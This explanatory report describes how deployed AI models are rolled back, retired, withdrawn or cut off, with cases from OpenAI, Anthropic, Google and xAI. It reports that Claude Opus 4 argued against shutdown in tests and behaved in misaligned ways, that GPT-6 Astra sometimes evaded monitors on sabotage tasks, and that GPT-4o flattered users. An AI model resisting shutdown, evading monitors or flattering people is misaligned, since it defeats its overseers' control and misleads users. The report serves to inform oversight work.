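# How Deployed AI Systems Are Turned Off in Practice

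## What is running when an AI model is deployed, and what can be turned off?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that a company has put into service so that people and programs can send it requests and get output. The model itself is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it. Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model to produce output, and "training" to mean the process that produces the weights. A deployment also includes servers, accounts, routing software, filters, and programs that call the model repeatedly. When people talk about turning a model off, they usually mean acting on these other parts and leaving the file in place.

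### The path of one request

When an employee at a firm presses a button in a bookkeeping application to have an AI model summarise an invoice, the application sends a request to an endpoint, the network address at which a model accepts requests. It usually does this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program asks another for something. The sample requests that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, publishes for its customers contain a secret key, the name of a model and the text to work on.

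A key, like a token or password, is a credential that lets a program use a service. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Admin API*, which govern access to the company's Claude models, a customer's administrator can deactivate any single key. A personal key also stops working when the administrator removes its owner from the organisation. A key that belongs to a service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) or to a shared workspace keeps working after the person who created it leaves. Removing a departing employee may therefore leave that employee's programs running.

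Model names and weights do not match one to one. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of its models in and out of service, the company accepts "claude-opus-4-5" as an undated name for a version whose full name includes a date. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are also one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Turning off access through one name would not by itself turn off access to the weights through the other.

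A router, which is software that directs traffic, then sends the request to one of many servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such system and the faults it had in August and September 2025. The company served Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three different kinds of chip. Its models were too large for one chip, so each running copy was split across tens of chips or more. Servers were grouped into separate pools for shorter and longer inputs, and on 5 August a fault began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong pool. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine load-balancing change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September. The fix had reached the company's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, while the rollout on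 Bedrock was still under way. These dates are for a repair of degraded service, so they don't indicate how long an emergency stop would take. The repair does show that a deployed model doesn't run on a single machine with a single switch, and that a change has to reach every pool on every platform.

Operators make such changes through the control plane, the systems they use to start, stop and reconfigure servers. Customers cannot access the provider's control plane; they see only the endpoint.

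The last part on the path is the safety filter. Anthropic uses classifiers, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect a potentially harmful request or output and block the response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how this works. A classifier can stop a request before the model has produced anything, or partway through an answer, in which case the application should discard the partial answer. The application receives a normal reply marked as a refusal, rather than an error message, and can have another Claude model take over the request. For about an hour after that, the API can send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute, so the model that answers may not be the one the application named.

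### What outlives the request

An ordinary request ends when the answer is complete, or earlier if the application closes the connection. A background job continues on a server after the user or program that started it has disconnected. OpenAI offers a background mode for tasks that take several minutes. The application receives an identifier, checks periodically whether the job has finished, and must send a separate cancel command to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, that command works only on jobs that began in background mode. Microsoft (2026) presents this persistence as a convenience, since its agents carry on through network failures and restarts of the customer's program, but it also makes the work harder to stop. An answer on the Microsoft Learn forum describes cancellation as "best effort" and warns that a job already under way may still complete. A forum reply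 is weak evidence about how the servers behave, but it is a reason to check that a cancelled job has ended.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so it can use tools and act over many steps. Each step is a new inference request, and between steps the agent may edit files, run programs or call other services. Anthropic hosts agents for its customers, and its *Start a session* distinguishes the agent (the configuration), the environment in which it works, and the session (one running instance). The environment may be an isolated machine in the cloud or, as Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains, the customer's own infrastructure. In that case, the model runs on Anthropic's servers, but its actions are carried out on the customer's. If the endpoint becomes unavailable, the agent cannot take another step, but a program it has already launched can finish without the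 model.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has stopped. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session can have the status "idle" while a workflow is still open, and a session that has a temporary error retries automatically. Some agents have no natural end. OpenAI (2026) describes its "dots", which run on the model GPT-6 Astra, as always-on.

A developer also keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at single points in training. Most never go into service. A customer may have a fine-tuned version, made by training the base model further on the customer's own examples. If the base model turns out to be dangerous, somebody must find and stop the fine-tuned version separately.

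Cloud companies also host copies, and it can be hard to tell who controls each one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude Fable 5.1 through two services, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). AWS operates Bedrock and sets its own dates for retiring models there, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud also has two such services, one run by Google and the other by Anthropic.

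A company that offers another developer's model inside its own product or cloud is a downstream provider. Examples range from AWS to the much smaller Make, whose customers assemble automated workflows from ready-made modules. Make warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two old Claude models would fail after that day. Make calls Anthropic's API, so when Anthropic shuts down a model, the modules that depend on it stop working.

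That dependence ends when the weights are on hardware the developer does not operate. Some customers run a licensed copy on their own machines, and developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Closing the developer's endpoint has no effect on these copies.

### Seven meanings of "turning off"

An instruction to turn a model off can therefore refer to different acts, and this report uses specific terms for four of them. A rollback replaces a model version or setting in service with an earlier one. Revocation cancels a particular user's, customer's or agent's permission to use a model or another service. Withdrawal makes a model unavailable to all its users, with or without notice. A retirement is a withdrawal that the developer announces in advance. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail.

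| Action | Who can do it | What it leaves running | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one request | The application that sent it, or the provider's safety filter | Everything else, including the same user's next request | Yes: the user can send it again, though the filter may stop it again |
| Stop one agent | The customer who started it, or the company that hosts it | Other agents, and programs the agent has already launched | In part: someone can restart the agent, but its past actions stand |
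| Roll back a version | Whoever operates the servers | The earlier version, for the same customers | Yes, while the newer version still exists |
| Revoke a customer's access | The provider, for a whole account; the customer's administrator, for a single key | The model, for everybody else, and any key that the revocation missed | Yes |
| Withdraw a model | The developer, together with cloud companies on the platforms they operate | Other models, and copies outside those platforms | Yes, while the weights exist |
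| Stop all inference | Whoever controls the servers or their power supply | Copies on other operators' hardware, and programs that agents launched elsewhere | Yes, by restarting the servers |
| Delete the weights | Whoever holds each copy | Every copy that somebody else holds | No, unless a copy survives |

A model that Anthropic calls "deprecated" still works, but the company has named a replacement and set, or will set, a retirement date. Once the model is "retired", requests to it fail with a "not found" error. The retired model still exists as a file, and Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Withdrawals without notice can also be reversed. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users on a US government order, and it restored access from the end of that month.

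Deletion is the only action in the table that destroys anything. It is also the one for which a developer's power depends most on who else has a copy. Stopping all inference has a similar limit, because an operator can switch off only its own machines.

### The "deployment corrections" taxonomy

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, was an early attempt to classify such measures. Its premise is that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others will arise as people find ways to get more out of a model after release. It borrows from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and sorts a developer's options into five groups.

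A developer can limit who uses a model by blocking particular people or groups, or by keeping an allowlist of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. Limits on frequency cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications. Limits on capability include filtering outputs, reducing how much text the model can consider at once, restricting its autonomy and retracting fine-tuned versions. Limits on use forbid high-stakes applications or cut the model off from outside tools. The fifth option is shutdown, which has four forms: removing the model from the market, disconnecting power to the part of the data center that hosts it, destroying the model and its associated systems, and barring redeployment until an independent review approves it. Market removal may have to include earlier versions if it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem.

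The argument for so many intermediate steps is that shutdown is disruptive and companies will hesitate over it. O'Brien and colleagues pointed to two quick withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. Neither system had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it. A developer whose model is built into hospitals' or power companies' software has much stronger reasons to wait, but it may be willing to cap prompts per hour immediately, with an exemption for emergency services.

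Partial measures can fail, though, as one of the paper's scenarios shows. A company finds that users are getting past its filters with attacks they developed on a rival's leaked model. It considers keeping access open for its vetted customers, but the attackers might break into those customers' accounts, so it removes its own model for everyone. The leaked model stays in circulation, and the company can only study a copy of it to improve its defences.

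That scenario is at the limit of what the scheme covers. O'Brien and colleagues confined it to models that a developer or another upstream party controls through an interface. They excluded open-source models such as Llama-2, for which they judged the restrictions "largely unenforceable". They also urged developers to deal carefully with partners who hold a model's weights.

Most of the seven actions in the table have a counterpart in the 2023 list, but stopping one particular agent does not. The nearest entries are general limits on autonomy and tools. Providers have since filled much of that gap by adding commands that cancel a background job or interrupt a hosted agent. They have also made some measures more targeted. For example, the paper proposed moving customers to an older model during an incident, and Anthropic's API now makes that kind of switch for a single refused request.

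The other addition is automatic monitoring of what agents do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the company monitors all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers and users intend. OpenAI had already announced monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, so a monitor can now halt an agent, as can the customer and the host. But when OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

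## How does a lab put an earlier version of a model back?

A rollback returns a service to a state that already worked, so engineers can start one before they understand what went wrong. For this to work, the lab must have kept the earlier version and everything that version needs to behave as it did before.

### The steps of a rollback

A lab has to keep more than the old model's weights, because a deployed model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt (instructions the operator places before every conversation), its filters, the code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities, and the router's settings. If engineers restore the old weights but leave a prompt written for the newer model, they may be running a combination that nobody has tested. A careful operator therefore saves each release as a set and marks it as known to be good only after it has handled real traffic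 for a while.

The weights of a large model fill much of a chip's memory, so a server often can't hold the old and new versions at the same time. Engineers first tell the router to stop sending new requests to a few servers. They let the answers in progress finish, load the old weights from storage and run some test prompts. Then they let a small share of users' requests through. Engineers call this first group a canary, and Anthropic ordinarily deploys changes to canary groups first. Staff watch error rates and response times, and if the fault was in the model's behaviour, they also have to check what it writes. If nothing goes wrong, they move on to a larger batch.

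Staff work in batches because the service has to stay up, and a busy service has few servers to spare. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI ran short of capacity for GPT-5.2 because one group of servers had not fully recovered from an earlier reassignment (OpenAI, 2026). Paying ChatGPT users got more errors than usual for about 105 minutes. During the repair, staff briefly assigned servers with an incompatible configuration, which caused further errors. In another incident, an automatic safeguard had been holding back a queue of server reassignments. OpenAI explained that when the safeguard was released, the whole queue ran at once and took multiple inference engines (the programs that run the model) out of service together. A rollback of weights also takes engines out of service and brings them back, and it can fail in the same ways, though neither of these incidents was a rollback.

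The last step is to confirm that no server still runs the faulty version. Engineers have to count the servers on each version and get the faulty one to zero, including machines that were offline for repair and will come back later. They also have to block the faulty version from being deployed again. A block of this kind failed at OpenAI in 2026. A configuration update had stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, and requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. A rollback restored service, but a separate bug kept the deployment system from blocking the faulty configuration, and an automated deployment applied it again, causing a second disruption.

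### A hypothetical rollback on 1,000 servers

This example uses invented numbers to show how long each step takes. Suppose a lab runs a model on 1,000 servers, each holding a full copy of the weights, and needs 900 of them to handle its traffic. The weights take up 1 terabyte, and each server can load 2 gigabytes a second, so loading takes a little over 8 minutes. Letting old requests finish takes 5 minutes and testing takes about 7, for a total of 20 minutes per server.

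The lab starts with 10 servers, which take 20 minutes to convert, and watches them for half an hour. The other 990 follow in ten batches of at most 100, the most the lab can spare at once. Each batch takes 20 minutes to convert and 10 to watch, so the whole operation takes 50 + 10 × 30 = 350 minutes, or nearly six hours. Three hours in, 410 servers run the old version, 100 are out of service and 490 are still answering users with the faulty version.

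Suppose the lab had kept a standby group of 900 servers with the old version already loaded. The router can send them 1% of the traffic, then 10%, then 50%, staying at each level for five minutes, and then send them all of it. The faulty version has another five minutes to finish the answers it has already started, and is then out of use.

| Method | Faulty version stops answering after | Effect on users | Extra servers |
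|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights in stages | 5 hours 25 minutes | Little, if the spare capacity holds | None |
| Switch to a loaded standby group | 20 minutes | Little | 900 |
| Take every server out at once and reload | 5 minutes | No new requests for about 20 minutes | None |

The switch therefore takes six hours mostly because the lab keeps the service running. A lab that accepts an outage can stop the faulty version almost immediately, but its storage would then have to supply 1,000 servers at once, at a rate of 2 terabytes a second. A full standby group of servers nearly doubles the hardware bill. A standby group of 100 servers would handle about a ninth of the traffic, which might be enough for hospitals and other customers who can't wait.

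### Why a prompt changes faster than weights

The system prompt is text that the model reads along with the user's request. Engineers change it by editing the stored text, and new requests then use the new version. They don't have to take servers out of service or load anything large into a chip's memory. The same is true when they change a filter's settings, such as how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. Replacing the classifier behind the filter does require loading new weights, but for a much smaller model.

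A new prompt can discourage a behaviour, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency remains and may reappear in conversations the prompt doesn't cover. Operators can use a prompt change to reduce harm while they prepare the slower rollback, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The update that went wrong began to reach users on 24 April, and OpenAI completed the release the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

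OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback, while users flooded social media with examples (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). By Sunday 27 April the company considered the problem clear, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said mitigated "much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. OpenAI said this took around 24 hours because it was keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. On Tuesday chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying subscribers would follow (MacRumors, 2025, *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update*). The 24 hours are therefore approximate, and some subscribers may have waited longer.

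The faulty version was in use for about five days from the start of its release. The rollback took one of those days, roughly as long as the release had. The lab spent most of the remaining time discovering the problem and deciding to act, which a faster rollback would not have shortened.

Goldman reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the change. The earlier version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the later one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the extracts are genuine, part of the fault was in the prompt. OpenAI traced the rest to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's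 early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that instructions alone might fail because a model told not to flatter may learn only to avoid obvious flattery. The rollback avoided this problem by removing the retrained weights, but it also brought back the earlier version's flaws. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

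Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this "the wrong call".

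Most of OpenAI's changes afterwards concerned how it decides whether to release a model. It committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers before some releases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one in advance. In its earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised users more control over the model's personality. Neither post includes a plan to make rollbacks faster.

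### Three faults at once: Anthropic in August and September 2025

Unlike OpenAI four months earlier, Anthropic did not know which change to reverse when users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first it had trouble telling these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and eventually found three separate faults. One was the routing error described earlier, and the other two arose on servers with Google's TPU chips.

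| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own platforms, Bedrock and Vertex AI | Corrected routing deployed from 4 September |
| Stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own API | Rolled back on 2 September |
| The most probable next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own API | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

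The pattern was hard to see because the errors were spread across platforms. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so an engineer looking at either platform would have seen almost no sign of a problem. Yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed no change. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

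The third fault shows that engineers can roll back a change without first reproducing the fault on every model. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The change exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on what had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 and later for Opus 3. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they never reproduced the fault there.

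The routing error needed a new fix, and Anthropic's records give different dates for its end. In *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on Anthropic's public status page, a notice of 9 September listed the error as resolved and gave 4 September as its last day. Anthropic's later postmortem shows the fix still going out until 16 September. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* (2025), a secondary timeline, gives 18 September for Bedrock. The gap between 4 and 16 September matters because "resolved" evidently meant that a fix had begun to go out, and some servers could still have been without it. Anthropic's dates for the third fault differ by only a day. The status page gives 26 August to 5 September, while the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the start and 4 September for the first rollback.

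OpenAI began reversing its release four days after starting it. Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for its routing error. Its engineers could roll back only a change they had identified, and for most of August they had not connected the complaints to any change.

### Reversals in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made Claude Code and two related products worse but did not affect the API or the inference servers. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long pauses were making the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. A change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions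 that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in a new version of the program. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It removed the line on 20 April after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

The faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, even though none of the reversals involved the model's weights and two only undid a setting or a line of the prompt. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Because a prompt is easy to change, an operator can introduce a fault as quickly as it can remove one. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it has also added gradual rollouts and "soak periods",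 in which a change runs for a while before it goes further.

OpenAI's public notices from 2026 contain much less detail. On 15 May the company began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. It applied a mitigation about eight hours later and declared the incident over on 17 May, according to the copy of its notices in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Terra gave some customers incomplete or malformed answers for about 10.5 hours on 14 August. A "mitigation" may be a rollback, a changed setting or a repair to some of the servers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI rolled back the model in either incident.

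### Turning off one feature

An operator can sometimes stop the harm by closing the part of the product where it occurs and leaving the model available elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in July 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that people could use privately or bring into public conversations on X. xAI changed code used by Grok's X account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the company's statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said outdated code in the update had made Grok susceptible to the content of users' existing posts, including extremist ones.

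Grok appeared to stop giving public text answers by Tuesday afternoon. It generated only images for a time, then stopped those too, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* noted that people could still talk to the chatbot privately, so The Post Millennial's description of Grok as "taken offline" was too broad. Storyboard18 put the freeze of the account on Tuesday evening. Both times fit xAI's statement that the faulty code was live for 16 hours, which would end at about 3 p.m. in California and 6 p.m. in New York.

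xAI then removed the code and, by its own account in eWEEK, overhauled the system to prevent a repeat. Closing the public replies bought time for that work without cutting off private users. It was a reasonable choice if the fault affected only what Grok read and posted on X. Had the cause been in the weights, the private chatbot would have had the same fault, and the company would have had to replace the model there as well.

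## How are old models retired and individual customers cut off?

Most models are retired even though nothing is wrong with them. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, so the company retires old ones to make room for new ones. Providers retire models many times a year and have set procedures for warning customers, refusing requests that arrive after retirement, and moving traffic to other models.

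### How much notice customers get

Companies use different names for the stages before a model is retired. OpenAI and Anthropic call a model "deprecated" between the announcement and the shutdown. Amazon Bedrock calls this stage "Legacy", but Anthropic uses "legacy" for a model that no longer gets updates and may be deprecated later. Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in two senses. Its documentation applies the word to a model that existing customers can still use, but its API labels that model "Deprecating" and uses "Deprecated" for one that has stopped working. An engineer who relied on the documentation's terms when writing a script to check that a model was off could get the wrong answer.

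AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models that Bedrock has launched since 7 September 2026, and the table uses its terms.

| Service | Minimum notice | Restrictions before the end date | A request after the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image models; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | None on ordinary use | Fails |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days | None on ordinary use | Fails with error 404 |
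| Google's Gemini API | Varied in 2026 from the same day to over three months | Google may remove the model from its AI Studio menu | Fails, or goes to a newer model |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | No new customers; idle customers may lose access after 15 days | Fails, unless the customer has a private arrangement |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days; 30 for previews | No new customers after 12 months of an 18-month life | Fails with error 410, or goes to a newer model |

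For every retirement it announced in 2026, Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice, close to its minimum. OpenAI's policy promises six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it told developers that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable when safety or compliance requires one, but it gives no such reason for these models in its list of retirements.

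Google retires models the fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October. From that day, Google redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In an emergency, the exceptions to minimum notice periods matter more than the minimums. Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" with shortened notice if a model has security or compliance problems. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Bedrock follows OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception. Neither Microsoft's policy nor OpenAI's sets a minimum notice for these cases. Anthropic gave no notice when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

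### What happens to a late request

Both error codes in the table are standard HTTP codes. A 404 means the server cannot find what the program asked for, and servers also usually return it for a misspelled name. A 410 means the item existed but has been permanently removed. A program that receives a 410 can therefore conclude that the model is retired, but after a 404, a person has to work out what happened.

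A request sent after a model is retired may still work, depending on which name the customer used for the model. A dated name refers to one fixed version. Anthropic's undated names for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 stop working on the same day as the dated ones. Providers can point other names to newer models. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so an application using that name changed models twice without anyone editing its code.

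Google now also redirects some model names that customers had chosen because they always pointed to the same model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, records that from 1 December 2026 requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash and were billed at that model's prices. Google had given a month's notice and warned that the newer model does not accept some of the old settings. An application that relies on those settings may break even though the name still works.

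Microsoft lets customers on its standard service choose whether a deployment upgrades as soon as a new default version appears, upgrades only when the old version retires, or never upgrades and stops working. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. It does not move customers who pay for reserved capacity, and Bedrock does not move any customers automatically.

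A failed request to a retired model disrupts the application, but the customer finds out at once. Redirecting the request to another model keeps the application running, but its owner may never have tested the replacement. Redirection lets a provider take a dangerous model out of use quickly without an outage, though hospitals and banks might still prefer an error to a model they haven't tested.

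### Retired in one place, running in another

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026. The same model is due to run on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Bedrock customers can expect to pay a higher price for it from January, set by Anthropic. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but it remained available in Bedrock's Canadian region until 27 November.

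Even on one platform, a model's end date may not apply to every customer. Bedrock allows private arrangements for continued access, and OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

The end dates for fine-tuning and fine-tuned models vary by provider. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with their base model. AWS blocks new fine-tuning once a model enters its notice period, but customers can keep running existing fine-tuned versions and set up new deployments of them. Google ended fine-tuning on the Gemini API in May 2025 but still offers it on its cloud platform.

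Microsoft keeps fine-tuned versions running much longer than their base models. It retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in March 2026, but customers' fine-tuned copies of it can run until 1 October 2027, and existing customers can keep training new ones until at least April 2027. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft's davevoutila (2026) explained the extension by noting that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through such versions. Because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, most of what the base model could do remains in service for 18 months after its retirement.

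### Why retirement is not deletion

When a provider retires a model, it removes the endpoint. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shut-down model as "completely turned off", with its endpoint no longer available. The definition does not cover what happens to the model's weights.

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all models it has publicly released, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't cover checkpoints that were never deployed or internal models whose use had ended before the pledge. It also doesn't require Anthropic to let anyone use the preserved models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitment as going further than anything he had seen from other labs.

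One of Anthropic's reasons was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it no other options, it resorted to what Anthropic called "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less alarming if it doesn't destroy them, and it also trains them to respond to it better. The other reasons were researchers' needs, users' attachment to the models and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them.

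The wording on weights was the same in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* in October 2026. The Decoder reported that the company has also put the pledge into Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its Claude app and to developers who ask for it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no promise to do the same for other models.

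Preservation makes a retirement reversible, which is useful if the replacement turns out worse, but it also leaves a file that somebody could steal or put back into service. The pledge contains no exception for a model that proves dangerous, so Anthropic would have to break or amend it before destroying one.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. In April, it had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flattering. Many users objected to GPT-4o's removal, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. LPCentre, a training company, called the removal unexpected and wrote that the confusion led OpenAI to restore access and improve its communication. Restoring the model was technically easy because OpenAI had kept serving it to developers through its API.

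OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it. Other versions of GPT-4o were scheduled to be retired later.

| Where people could use GPT-4o | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | February 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, the version tuned for ChatGPT | February 2026 |
| Microsoft's standard service, versions of May and August 2024 | 31 March 2026 |
| Microsoft's service, version of November 2024 | 1 October 2026 |
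| OpenAI's API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft's service, customers' fine-tuned copies | 1 October 2027 |

People disagreed about what the protests meant. One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to sycophancy, emotional mirroring and reinforcing delusions. On this view, people resisted the model's retirement because it was so good at pleasing them, which made the campaign to save it a symptom of the problem. The concern about sycophancy fits OpenAI's own account of the April update. But the campaign alone is weak evidence of harm, since people also protest when a company discontinues a product that simply suits them. Anthropic regarded users' fondness for Opus 3 as a reason to keep that model available.

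Whoever is right about the cause, the episode gives another reason a company might hesitate to shut down a model. O'Brien and colleagues were thinking of businesses that build a model into their operations, but GPT-4o's defenders included people who used it for conversation, and their objections led OpenAI to reverse a decision it had already carried out.

### Cutting off one customer

Disabling a key is the narrowest form of revocation and the natural response when a key leaks. It does little against a customer who is misusing the model on purpose, because they can create another key. To stop that customer, the provider has to suspend the account, which disables all its keys.

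A provider can also cut off a customer's access to a single model. Google Cloud offers Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a variant for defensive security work, only to customers on an approved list. If Google removed a customer from the list, that customer would lose the variant but could still use ordinary Gemini models.

When a reseller or an application serves thousands of users, the provider may see only the company's account. Suspending that account for one person's misuse cuts off all the other users. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a partial remedy in an entry for 11 November 2026. The reseller can attach an anonymised user identifier to each request. Google can then attribute a violation to one user, which helps it avoid acting against the whole project.

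This works only if the reseller cooperates. A reseller that profits from banned users could omit the identifier or give the same person a new one each week. Google would then have to choose between tolerating the misuse and suspending everyone who uses the reseller's account.

Blocks on whole countries rely on indirect evidence. A provider can check the internet address a request comes from, the country of the payment card and the telephone number used at sign-up. A VPN, which passes traffic through a computer elsewhere, defeats the address check, and a helper abroad can supply the card and the number. A block by ownership covers any firm controlled from a barred country, including foreign subsidiaries that would pass every location check. But a request does not show who owns the sender, so staff have to look at company records. A front company with no visible link to the real buyer may still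 get through.

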